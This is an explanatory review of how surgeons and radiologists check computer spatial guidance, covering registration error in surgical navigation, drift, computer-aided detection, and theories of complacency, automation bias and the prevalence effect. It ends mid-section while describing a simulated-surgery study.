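# How experts verify machine spatial guidance under time pressure, and when they stop

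## What surgeons and radiologists check, and what they check it against

Surgeons and radiologists often use spatial guidance, which is computer output that gives a position in the body or a place to act. A surgical navigation system tracks the surgeon's instruments with a camera and shows their position on a scan of the patient, so that the surgeon can aim at bone or tumor that is out of sight. Image-reading software marks places on an X-ray, scan or live video that resemble disease. Both kinds of system can be wrong, and the surgeon or radiologist is responsible for the result. Verification means comparing the machine's output with other evidence before acting on it.

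*Image-Guided Surgery*, Labadie and Fitzpatrick's textbook for ear, nose and throat surgeons, compares surgical navigation to satellite navigation in a car, including the accidents each can lead to. The person who most wants guidance is often least able to tell from the surroundings that it is wrong. A driver in unfamiliar mountains can follow a suggested shortcut into a snowstorm, and a surgeon at the edge of his or her skill can follow misplaced crosshairs into healthy tissue.

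### One screw, from scan to final X-ray

To fuse vertebrae, a surgeon anchors metal rods to them with screws that run through the pedicles, the short bridges of bone on either side of the spinal canal. Friedlander, Külling and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement*, cite pedicle widths of 4 to 5.5 mm in the neck and 3.5 to 5 mm in the upper chest, which leave little room for a screw. A screw that leaves the bone can injure a nerve or a blood vessel.

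*Power-drill fluoroscopy-controlled technique as an alternative to navigation-assisted pedicle screw placement* (Corr, Kareem and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss spine center places pedicle screws with navigation. The surgeon exposes the back of the spine and clamps a reference frame, a rigid piece that the camera can track, to the lowest exposed spinous process (one of the bony knobs that run down the middle of the back). The computer then calculates every position relative to that frame. The display can be accurate only while the frame stays fixed to the bone, and the surgeon can check this by feeling whether the clamp is loose.

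The team then takes a three-dimensional X-ray scan, and software computes the registration, which is the alignment between the stored images and the patient's body. Nobody can directly see whether each point on the scan matches the same point on the bone, so the surgeon checks a sample of points. The surgeon touches several landmarks (the tips of the spinous processes, the edges of the bony arches, the small joints between vertebrae) with a tracked pointer and looks at whether the pointer on the screen rests on the same landmarks. The bone is an independent reference, meaning it provides evidence about the true position that does not come from the system being tested. If the positions don't match, the surgeon checks the frame for looseness and, if necessary, repeats the scan and the registration.

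The computer calculates the position of the drill guide's tip from the markers on its handle, so a bent or badly calibrated guide will appear in the wrong place even when the registration is perfect. The Swiss team rechecks each instrument immediately before use. The surgeon then chooses an entry point and an angle on the screen, lines up the tracked guide and drills a channel 3.2 mm wide while watching the display. The display shows a drawing of the drill moving in a stored picture, while the real drill tip is inside the bone, where nobody can see it.

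After drilling, the surgeon slides a thin probe down the channel and feels for a hole in its wall. This is the first evidence about the channel itself that doesn't depend on the registration. Once all the screws are in, X-rays or a second three-dimensional scan show their actual positions.

When the same team places screws without navigation, it takes X-rays earlier, before the screw goes in. The surgeon puts a short wire into the drilled channel, takes X-rays from the front and the side, and redirects the channel if it strays. Corr and colleagues compared 35 matched patients per method. Of the 224 screws placed without navigation, 97.8% were inside the pedicle or less than 2 mm outside it, compared with 93.5% of the 154 navigated screws. The study used past records from one hospital, and the two methods differ in much more than X-ray timing, so its results don't establish that the earlier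 check made the difference. It does show that surgeons can independently check a trajectory while it is still easy to change.

### Registration error, and the number on the screen

In its classic form, registration starts from fiducials: points that someone can identify both on the scan and on the patient, such as adhesive markers, tiny bone screws or natural landmarks. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, sets out the mathematics. Call the fiducials' positions on the scan xᵢ and their positions on the patient yᵢ. The software looks for one rotation R and one shift t that bring the two sets as close together as possible. The mismatch that remains is the fiducial registration error (FRE):

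FRE² = (1/N) Σ |R xᵢ + t − yᵢ|²

where N is the number of fiducials. The surgeon cares about a different quantity. Suppose the target, say a tumor, lies at p on the scan and really lies at q in the patient. The target registration error (TRE) is the distance between where the system places the target and where it is:

TRE = |R p + t − q|

The computer has both sets of points, so it can calculate the fiducial error, but it cannot calculate the target error because q is unknown.

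The fiducial error can be 0.0 mm when every target inside the skull is 5 mm out of place. Suppose four markers on a patient's scalp all slide 5 mm to the left between the scan and the operation. The software finds a shift that matches the markers perfectly, but that shift misplaces the targets because they did not move with the scalp.

Nothing so tidy has to happen for the number to mislead. Whoever marks the fiducials makes small random errors, the fiducial localization error (FLE). For errors that are equally large at every marker and in every direction, Fitzpatrick gives these average values:

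FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE²

TRE² = (FLE²/N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

The d's are the target's distances from the three main axes of the marker arrangement, and the f's are the markers' own typical distances from those axes. Only the formula for the target error includes the layout of the markers. For four markers at the corners of a square with 60 mm sides and a localization error of 1 mm, the typical fiducial error is 0.7 mm. The typical target error is 0.5 mm at the center of the square and 1.7 mm at a point 120 mm beneath it. If the sides are shortened to 30 mm, the fiducial error is still 0.7 mm, but the error at the deep target rises to 3.3 mm.

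Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved to a first approximation that, with a given system and layout, an unusually low fiducial error does not mean an unusually accurate registration. The proof assumes that localization errors follow a normal distribution of fixed size. His later lecture reports 100,000 simulated registrations with four markers on top of the head and a target near the base of the skull, in which the correlation between the two errors was 0.004. A very high fiducial error is still worth heeding, since it suggests that a marker has moved or the equipment has failed. Dropping the worst-fitting marker is the obvious response to a poor number, but in his simulations it lowered the average fiducial error and raised the average target error.

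Many systems match the shape of a surface instead of using markers. The surgeon sweeps a pointer or a laser over the face or exposed bone, and the software searches the scan for the matching shape. It can find a close match in the wrong place. In a Stockholm group's study of spinal navigation, *Automatic image registration on intraoperative CBCT compared to Surface Matching registration* (2024), the software matched the exposed vertebra to one of its neighbors on the scan in five cases, mostly in the chest, where adjacent vertebrae look much alike.

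In *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching*, the same group (Frisk, Jensdottir and colleagues, 2024) registered 22 brain surgery patients by surface matching and checked each registration on anatomical landmarks before accepting it. They then put four tiny screws into the skull near the planned incision and touched them with the tracked pointer. The accepted registrations were off by 6.6 mm on average and 12.4 mm in the worst case. Registration from a fresh scan on the operating table reduced the average error to 1.0 mm. Three of the authors work for the company that makes the navigation system, and part of the surface-matching error (they estimate 1.7 mm) comes from aligning two kinds of scan for the comparison. The gap is still large, because the skin of the face sags and stretches when the patient lies prone or with the head turned, and a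 face is a poor guide to the back of the skull. A landmark check confirms accuracy only near the landmark. Simulated surgery has tested how well people notice a misalignment when they look for one.

### How a good registration goes bad

A registration can become less accurate during an operation. Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013), in *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, followed 55 consecutive brain operations, touching fixed measuring points on the head clamp and the skull at set stages. The error averaged 2.9 mm at the outset. Attaching the surgical drapes added 2.7 mm, attaching the skin retractors 1.2 mm, and opening the skull 1.0 mm. The added error also grew with time, averaging 1.3 mm after half an hour and 4.4 mm after five and a half hours.

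The loss gives no warning because the camera tracks the frame and the instruments but not the skull. If someone leans on the frame and it turns slightly, the computer still correctly reports the instrument's position relative to the frame, and the picture stays as sharp as before.

Newer measurements also show the error growing during surgery. In the Stockholm patients, the error of the scan-based registration rose from 1.0 mm before draping to 2.9 mm after it and 4.1 mm at the end of surgery. One patient accounts for roughly half of the rise between the first two measurements. That patient's error jumped by 21 mm, probably because someone had remounted the frame wrongly when exchanging it for a sterile one. The surgeons noticed and stopped using the navigation. Frisk and colleagues suspect that smaller remounting errors go unnoticed, which is plausible because 3 mm on a skull is much easier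 to miss than 21 mm.

Tissue can move while the frame stays still. As the surgeon opens the skull and begins to remove a tumor, the brain sinks and changes shape, which is called brain shift. *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (2025) distinguishes simple displacement from elastic deformation and calls deformation the harder problem. It is harder because the single rotation and shift described above cannot represent a brain that has bent. The paper's remedy is to take a new ultrasound image during the operation and realign the old scan to it.

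In the spine, the bones move against each other. Friedlander and colleagues pressed on the neck vertebrae of a cadaver with a force of 30 newtons, about what they expected from placing a screw, and tracked each vertebra separately. When they pushed the third vertebra, it moved 2.8 mm and the one above it moved 2.0 mm. If the frame had been on the upper one, the display would have missed 0.8 mm of the movement. Across the neck, the missed movement averaged 0.6 mm one vertebra away from the frame, 1.2 mm two away and 1.5 mm three away. The study used one specimen, with two naturally fused vertebrae, and was funded by a company that sells a robot for holding vertebrae still. The pattern is what one would expect from mechanics, though, and errors of this size matter in a pedicle 4 mm wide.

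So the screw at the far end of the row needs its own check. *Real-Time navigation calibration for pedicle screw placement in neurofibromatosis Type 1–associated scoliosis* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one for severely curved spines, where the frame sits on the hip bone. The surgeon sticks a needle into the vertebra that will receive the screw and compares the needle's position with the navigation image. A difference of up to 2 mm and 5 degrees is acceptable, and the surgeon allows for it when aiming. If the difference is larger, the team rechecks the frame, the camera's line of sight and the instruments, and sometimes takes a new scan. The surgeons counted 99 breaches of the bone among 644 screws placed with this check, and 295 among 584 placed without it. The comparison is retrospective, and the paper's percentages divide each group's breaches by the other group's screw total,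 but the difference remains after correcting this error.

### Independent references and self-checks

Some checks test much less than they appear to. In one scoliosis series, *Simultaneous Single‐Position Oblique Lumbar Interbody Fusion and Percutaneous Pedicle Screw Fixation*, the team verified its instruments by placing each tip in a small hollow in the reference frame before attaching the frame to the patient. This is a sensible test of the instrument and the camera, but it provides no information about the patient.

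Comparing two displays has the same limit. *Augmented-reality-assisted minimally invasive quad-rod spinopelvic fixation for spinopelvic dissociation*, a 2026 report on pelvic surgery, describes surgeons who see the planned screw paths through a headset and use the ordinary navigation views for additional confirmation. If the headset and the monitor use the same registration, they will agree whether or not it is right. The surgeons' more important checks are verifying the registration before they start and looking for the anatomical landmarks. The fiducial error on the screen is also a limited check, since it compares the system's fit with the system's own input.

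The errors a reference can reveal depend on when it was made. Wilson, Fontenot and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery*, put 4 mm screws into the top and bottom spinous processes before the scan. The screws show up in the images as bright metal, so touching them later with a tracked instrument checks for errors from the scan onward. The surgeons also find them easier to judge by eye than bare bone. In brain surgery, some teams drill small marks around the opening in the skull and record their positions through the navigation system. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* (2022) points out that these marks reveal drift after the recording but not errors that were already there.

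A fresh X-ray provides an independent check, but it is two-dimensional. Some systems align a three-dimensional scan to one or two live X-ray images, a task called 2D/3D registration. Unberath, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions*, write that the most straightforward way to verify the result is to look at the overlay and judge whether the outlines coincide, but they object that this yields no measurement. A single view also gives little information about depth, so an overlay can look right from the front while the bone is too near or too far. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that current robots typically carry out a plan without any independent test of the registration, so the robot reproduces any error in the bone unless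 the system or the operator happens to catch it.

### Marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places in a medical image, such as a possible tumor on a mammogram or a polyp on the wall of the colon. In second-reader use, the radiologist searches the whole image unaided and forms a judgment, then turns on the marks and reconsiders. In concurrent use, the marks are visible from the start. Second-reader use takes longer because it adds another look after a complete search, but it gives the radiologist an independent judgment to compare with the marks. In concurrent use, the radiologist never forms a separate judgment, and the marks can direct their attention before the search begins.

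Radiologists have one advantage over surgeons, which is that their independent reference, the image itself, is already in front of them. They can check a mark by looking closely at one spot, but to check that the software has missed nothing, they have to search the rest of the image, which is the work the software might have saved them.

Experts using machine guidance can make two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output. For example, a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow, or a surgeon drills along a displayed path that actually runs into the spinal canal. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not point it out, such as when a radiologist passes over an unmarked tumor or a surgeon keeps working with a displaced frame because no warning appeared. Omission errors are harder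 to count because radiologists also miss tumors without software. A missed, unmarked tumor is therefore not evidence that the software contributed unless it is compared with what the same readers find unaided.

### What is in use

Wilson and colleagues cite a study of 183,620 spinal fusion patients in which the share of operations using navigation rose from 0.38% in 2010 to 10.76% in 2017. Newer products overlay AI output on live images. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized TESSA, a system that builds a three-dimensional model of a patient's joint from an earlier scan and lays it over the video from inside the joint. Becker's Spine Review adds that its first approved use is to help place the tunnel in the thigh bone that will hold a new knee ligament. The surgeon can compare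 the overlay with the bone surface in the same picture, but can't check the tunnel's course beneath that surface this way.

Other cleared systems work on moving targets. Intuitive Surgical's lung biopsy software, which MedTech Dive describes, compares live images with the original plan and adjusts the route when the nodule has moved since the earlier scan. That addresses one of the failures described above, but it also gives the physician another computed position to verify. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists a program that marks polyps on colonoscopy video during the examination. These marks are necessarily concurrent, because the doctor sees them while the video keeps moving.

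### Three kinds of time pressure

In colonoscopy, the polyp is in view for a few seconds, so any check has to happen in that time. Experimenters create the same kind of fixed deadline when they switch an image off after a set time.

By contrast, a radiologist with a workload quota can study any one image for as long as he or she likes, but must still finish a long list by the end of the shift. Extra time on one image leaves less for the others, and each loses so little that no single decision to skip a check seems harmful.

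In the operating room, the pressure is mostly to avoid prolonging the operation. There is no fixed deadline that prevents another check, but the patient stays under anesthesia while it lasts. Frisk and colleagues estimate about ten minutes for a scan-based registration and five for surface matching. Touching a landmark takes far less time, while a new scan also adds radiation. *Minimally Invasive, CT Neuronavigated Posterolateral Pedicle Screw Placement in Upper Cervical Spine*, a 2026 series of operations on the upper neck, reports a median of three scans per patient and describes the total dose as a burden to weigh against accuracy. The needle check may also lengthen operations, which averaged 354 minutes in the group that used it and 320 in the other group. Li and colleagues call that difference statistically insignificant, although the narrow spreads they report would make it clearly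 significant. Because accuracy declines over the hours, surgeons have the most reason to recheck late in a long operation, when another delay is least welcome.

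## Theories of why people check a reliable machine less

A surgeon who skips a second scan late in a long operation may be careless, or may have correctly judged that the risk was too small to justify the delay. The two look the same to an observer, and psychologists and engineers have argued since the early 1980s over how to tell them apart, mostly with pilots and control-room operators in mind. Much of their work should also apply to spatial guidance, although a surgeon using a drill is not just monitoring a machine.

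### Complacency and automation bias

In this literature, complacency means monitoring a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) lists three elements on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, looks at it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment, so it concerns what people decide rather than how often they look. A surgeon who has not touched a landmark for two hours may be complacent. A radiologist shows automation bias by looking straight at a harmless shadow and calling it suspicious because the software marked it. Looking more often would not necessarily prevent that error.

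The third element in the definition is problematic. Some researchers infer complacency only after someone has missed an error. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because the missed error is both the evidence of complacency and its effect. By that standard, a surgeon who never checks the registration would not count as complacent until the frame slipped and the surgeon missed it. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should, but someone must first determine how often that is.

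### Competing tasks and a machine that rarely fails

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and proposed that attention is central to both. They start from the fact that people using a machine usually have other work to do at the same time. A surgeon placing a screw, for example, has to control bleeding, hold the guide steady and feel how the drill is cutting, while also checking the navigation occasionally.

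If the surgeon neglects the bleeding, blood soon covers the bone, but neglecting to check the navigation usually has no consequence because the registration is usually good enough. So the surgeon shifts attention to the manual work, sometimes deliberately but often not. When the screws turn out fine, skipping the check appears to have done no harm. The surgeon then relies on the system a little more readily and gives the next patient's registration a little less attention. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this process to learned carelessness. Noticing an error can reverse it, but an unnoticed error strengthens it because it looks like another success.

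The same loop can develop quickly and without any machine. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway line in 2015. A track crew had walked back from their work site in the morning without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

The best support for the attentional account is that complacency depends on having other tasks to do. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference. Eye-tracking studies also found that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. Moving that display to the center of the screen did not solve the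 problem, so putting an overlay in the surgeon's line of sight may not help either.

Attention explains commission errors less completely. Someone who follows a wrong output may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in, and both are failures of attention. But a person can also take in the contrary evidence and decide that the machine is probably right anyway. That is a judgment about which source to trust, and it can be sensible if the machine has the better record.

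Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit the workload, so someone with too little to do has less attention available when something goes wrong. This is nearly the opposite of Parasuraman and Manzey's theory, in which a surgeon checks too little because of being busy. Both could be right about different moments, since drilling into a pedicle keeps a surgeon busy, while reading the two-hundredth normal mammogram of the day may leave a radiologist underoccupied. Taking tasks away from people should improve their checking if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, but could harm it if Young and Stanton are.

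Neither mechanism requires anyone to have become overconfident. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a connectionist simulation, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. It reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, the effect of variable reliability and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. This suggests that ordinary learning could be enough to explain these effects, though a simulation that matches people's behavior may still work differently from people. Attitudes probably matter too. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online workers how often they would check various imaginary systems under a high workload. Attitudes toward monitoring predicted the answers (a correlation of magnitude 0.42), but attitudes toward using automation to ease one's workload did not. These answers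 are weak evidence of how people behave during surgery, because they only report what people say they would do.

### Bainbridge on the work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge's earlier and bleaker analysis, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), was mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, much of which is waiting for the machine to fail. People do this very badly. According to the studies Bainbridge cited on vigilance, which means watching for rare signals, even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Later research has found this kind of watching effortful, although it looks restful. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) goes further than Bainbridge and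 argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people, including surgeons in long procedures.

The half-hour figure fits some specialists better than others. Watching colonoscopy video for polyps is close to a vigilance task. A surgeon looks at the navigation display briefly between other actions and can check it deliberately at any moment. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes between people getting worse at picking out rare signals the longer they spend on a task and people becoming complacent because their system almost never fails. Its example of the second is a system that fails once in ten million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of any error. Surgical navigation is much less reliable than that, and failures as obvious as the 21 mm jump in Stockholm should keep surgeons warier than airline pilots.

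Bainbridge's deeper objection, which would hold even if people never tired, is that monitoring an automatic system can be "an impossible task." An organization installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only check whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgment that the computer was brought in to replace.

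This objection is too strong for spatial guidance, because an independent reference, such as a bony landmark, lets a person test the answer without repeating the calculation. The objection is much stronger where no such reference exists, as with the position of a drill tip deep inside bone. Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can hide a failure until it is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A navigation picture that stays sharp while the frame slips hides the failure instead.

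Formal routines don't necessarily keep people attentive. Plants made operators write down instrument readings for this purpose, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone can likewise tick "registration verified" on a surgical checklist without paying attention to the registration. Alarms can do some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working.

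Operators can also lose the skill of checking. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it and getting feedback. An out-of-practice operator who takes over and sees an odd reading can't easily tell whether the machine or their own clumsy correction caused it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

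### When checking less is the right choice

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the use of the label "complacent." In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals, when the behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design." Their main argument is that a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them at once. There is a best rate for checking each one, which depends on how quickly it changes and how serious a missed change would be. A slow, steady instrument needs few looks. Someone who looks at exactly the best rate will still miss whatever happens between looks. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than the best rate.

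Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to make that comparison in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned costs to the ways people could divide their attention in a simulated flight task with one automated part, calculated the best strategy, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. In this task the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify looking less. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor in a more costly way than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The result partly supports each side, and it depends on the costs that Bagheri and Jamieson chose.

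A simpler model makes the trade-off visible. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of checking. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time (p = 0.01), a check finds 30% of its errors (d = 0.3), and an error is 500 times as bad as having to make a check (L = 500, c = 1). The left side is then 1.5, which is greater than c, so checking is worthwhile.

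Suppose a better machine is wrong only once in two hundred times. The left side falls to 0.75, so checking is no longer worthwhile, and on these numbers a specialist is right to stop. Every remaining error will then get through, and after one of them does harm, an investigator might well attribute it to complacency. Yet errors now get through in only 0.5% of cases, down from 0.7% with the old machine, when checks missed 70% of its errors.

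Time pressure affects both sides of the inequality, raising c because checking takes time from other work and lowering d because a hurried check covers less. A surgeon who touches one landmark instead of four will miss a misalignment that shows only at the far end of the exposed bone. With the first machine, checking is no longer worthwhile if c doubles to 2, or if d halves to 0.15, which lowers the left side to 0.75. Smaller changes can have the same effect together. If c is 1.3 and d is 0.24, the left side is 1.2, which is less than c. Experiments with deadlines have measured how far performance falls.

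By the same arithmetic, checking can still be worthwhile under pressure. If registration drift doubles p over several hours while c also doubles, the check returns 3 against a c of 2, a larger net gain than at the start.

The result also depends on whose loss is counted in L. The patient bears most of the harm from a misplaced screw, while the surgeon and the hospital bear most of the burden of checking for one. A surgeon who felt only half of the patient's loss would get 0.75 in the first example and stop checking, which would be rational for the surgeon but wrong for the patient. Applying Moray and Inagaki's test therefore also requires deciding whose interests set the best rate.

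Limited attention can leave even a careful planner unprepared for rare faults. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, built an economic model to explain why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The people in the model plan for different contingencies but can process only so much information. They are unprepared for a situation when it is improbable, when the best action in it is unrelated to the best action in normal times, and when people gain by acting alike. A displaced reference frame meets the first two conditions: it is uncommon, and the right response is to stop and scan again when everything else about the operation gives reason to carry on. The third condition has no obvious counterpart at the operating table.

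### How missed errors mislead the checker

The calculation so far assumes that the checker knows p. In practice, people estimate it from the errors they catch. In the first example, the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the check finds 30% of its errors, so the checker sees an error in 0.3% of cases and misses one in 0.7%. If the checker takes 0.3% to be the machine's error rate, the left side becomes 0.003 × 0.3 × 500 = 0.45, which is less than 1. The checker then stops, although the left side is 1.5 at the true error rate and checking is still worthwhile.

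The calculation wrongly allows for imperfect checking twice. The observed rate is already low because the checks miss most errors, and the calculation then multiplies it by d again. Dividing the observed rate by d would recover the true 1%, but the checker needs later evidence of the missed errors to know d. Surgeons can get some of this evidence from a scan after the operation, but a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for a year or more, if ever.

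The checker can ignore p and multiply the rate of catches by the loss avoided, which gives the correct answer, 0.003 × 500 = 1.5. This shortcut works only for someone who counts catches per check. A radiologist who looks closely at half the cases but remembers catches as a share of all cases will recall a rate of 0.15%, which gives 0.0015 × 500 = 0.75. So when people count this way, the less they check, the safer the machine appears to them and the less accurate the shortcut becomes.

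Chance adds to the problem, because many conscientious people would check for a long time without catching an error. If checks catch an error in 0.3% of cases, about 55% of people would find none in their first 200 checks, and about 22% would find none in their first 500.

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) analyze a formal version of this feedback in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*. In their model, an authority uses its record of past infractions to decide when and how intensely to monitor people. What it monitors determines what enters the record, and the underlying conditions change without the authority seeing them. They prove that if the authority considers only the immediate payoff of each decision, its historical data becomes worthless. The parallel is imperfect, because people may change their behavior when they expect monitoring and a navigation system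 will not. But in both cases, a check whose immediate benefit doesn't justify the effort can still be worth making for what it reveals about the error rate.

### Why people miss rare targets more often

So far d has been a fixed number, but it tends to fall as errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this pattern, called the prevalence effect, in 2005 with a task modeled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

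Part of the explanation is that people learn from experience when to give up a search. If nearly every search ends in "nothing there," a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right, so they stop sooner and sometimes stop before reaching the target. The other part concerns what they make of doubtful evidence. A surgeon touches a landmark and the pointer on the screen sits 2 mm off the bone. Either the registration has shifted or the surgeon touched the wrong spot. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, gives the point at which to call it an error: when the evidence is at least

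((1 − p)/p) × (F/L)

times as likely under a real error as under a correct output. F is the cost of a false alarm. If F and L are equal, the threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is wrong. Dismissing a doubtful mismatch is therefore often correct when errors are rare.

But F and L are seldom equal in medicine. If F is 10 for a false alarm that leads to a needless repeat scan, and L is 500 for a missed error, the threshold at a 1% error rate falls from 99 to about 2. People who adjust for the rarity of errors but not for the stakes will dismiss far too many signs of error.

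Computer-aided detection can make the remaining targets even rarer, so as the software improves, searching for them becomes less necessary but also harder to do well. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer and the software marks nine cancers in ten. A radiologist who searches the unmarked tissue is then looking for a cancer present in only 1 in 2,000 women.

### What the theories predict for experts

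Expertise combines skill at the task with long use of a particular machine, and the two can have opposite effects on how much an expert checks the machine. According to the attentional account, a surgeon who drills almost automatically has more attention to spare for the navigation than a trainee does, but learns over years of uneventful use to direct it elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener wrote in 1981, in a passage Aerossurance also quotes, that the experience, training and knowledge meant to prevent accidents contribute to complacency.

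Bainbridge's argument suggests that generations of surgeons will differ in how well they can check navigation. A surgeon who placed hundreds of screws by feel before using navigation has a sense of where the bone should be, and can notice when the screen shows it somewhere else. A surgeon who trained with navigation from the start may have as many years in the job but much less to check the screen against. The older surgeon's advantage will also fade without practice.

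If people sample their machines well, experts should check less often than novices but at better moments, such as after someone bumps the frame or before placing the screw farthest from it. Counting only how often they check would then make them look careless. Experts also have more cases from which to estimate the machine's error rate. But that estimate leaves out every error they missed, so more cases can't correct it and may only make them more certain of it.

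Expertise gives little protection against the prevalence effect, because the effect depends on what people have seen recently. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The study used no detection software, so it measures the effect of rarity alone. It also suggests that trainees who learn from teaching collections full of disease may search well at first and less well once they begin routine screening.

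*Understanding Is Key* is a rare study of experts, here railway signallers, using automation in their ordinary work. Signallers who understood the automation better and had more faith in it were more content to let it run unmonitored, and they intervened less. Their understanding of the automation distinguished frequent from infrequent interveners better than their views of its reliability or competence did. Moray and Inagaki could interpret this as good sampling by people who knew when the system needed attention, while Parasuraman and Manzey could interpret it as the start of complacency. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing how often the automation went wrong while nobody was watching.

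## Simulated surgery with wrong or distracting guidance

In a simulation, experimenters create the guidance errors themselves, so they can count how many went unnoticed, which nobody can do in a real operation. They can also put something unexpected in plain view and ask afterward who saw it. However, simulations are less realistic because no patient can be hurt and many participants are students or engineers rather than surgeons. Most groups also have fewer than 20 people.

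### When checking is the whole task

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have run several studies in which people judge the 2D/3D registration of a scan to a live X-ray. The participants did not have to steady a drill or control bleeding while they did this. If people missed errors only because other work distracted them, these participants should have caught nearly all the errors.

Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023), in *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, asked 22 people to judge simulated misalignments on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. They compared three displays. The neutral display drew only the outline of the bone where the software had placed it. The attention-guiding display added circles around regions where the outline and the X-ray might not match. The correspondence-suggesting display instead added arrows from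 the outline to X-ray features that might fit it better.

Participants did slightly better than chance with all three displays. When the researchers used one fixed cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable registrations, the arrows gave the highest accuracy, 65.1%. When they set a separate cut-off for each display, the circles gave the highest, 70.4%, which still left about three judgments in ten wrong. On the F1 score, another common measure of classification, the circles led with the fixed cut-off and the arrows with the separate ones. Both aids seem to help a little, but there is no clear reason to prefer one.

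A year later, in *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath studied where people look during this task. They also recruited 22 people and used the same three displays, so the two studies may share participants. Cho and colleagues told conference reviewers that all the participants had a background in medical imaging, image processing or both. The eye tracker failed for 12 of the 22, often because they wore glasses or shifted in their seats, leaving ten people.

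The researchers divided each image into square patches. Each patch i received a weight wᵢ, which was larger where the X-ray matched the computed image of the scan poorly. If a person's gaze came to rest on patch i a total of fᵢ times, that person's weighted count of looks was

Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

For the same number of looks, the count is higher when they land on badly matched places than when they land on places that match well. People judged the misalignment more accurately when this count was higher. With the count and the error both scaled from 0 to 1, going from the lowest count to the highest was associated with an error about 0.22 smaller. The probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance alone (the p-value) was 0.016. Weighted looking time gave almost the same result. Neither how widely the gaze spread over the image nor how unpredictably it moved from place to place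 had a detectable relationship with accuracy.

The link between looking longer at the right places and judging better may not be causal. A badly misaligned image has more mismatched area to look at and may also be easier to judge, so the images themselves could explain part of the link. Skill could also explain it, if people who are good at the task know where to look. Ten participants are too few to separate these explanations.

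### Raising the stakes

Accepting a bad registration in an office harms no one, so participants in these studies may not have tried very hard. *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared an office with a mock operating room. The 21 volunteers, recruited at a university, first practiced in an office on six X-ray cases, each showing the registration of a single vertebra. The task imitated vertebroplasty, in which a surgeon must place a needle precisely inside a vertebra.

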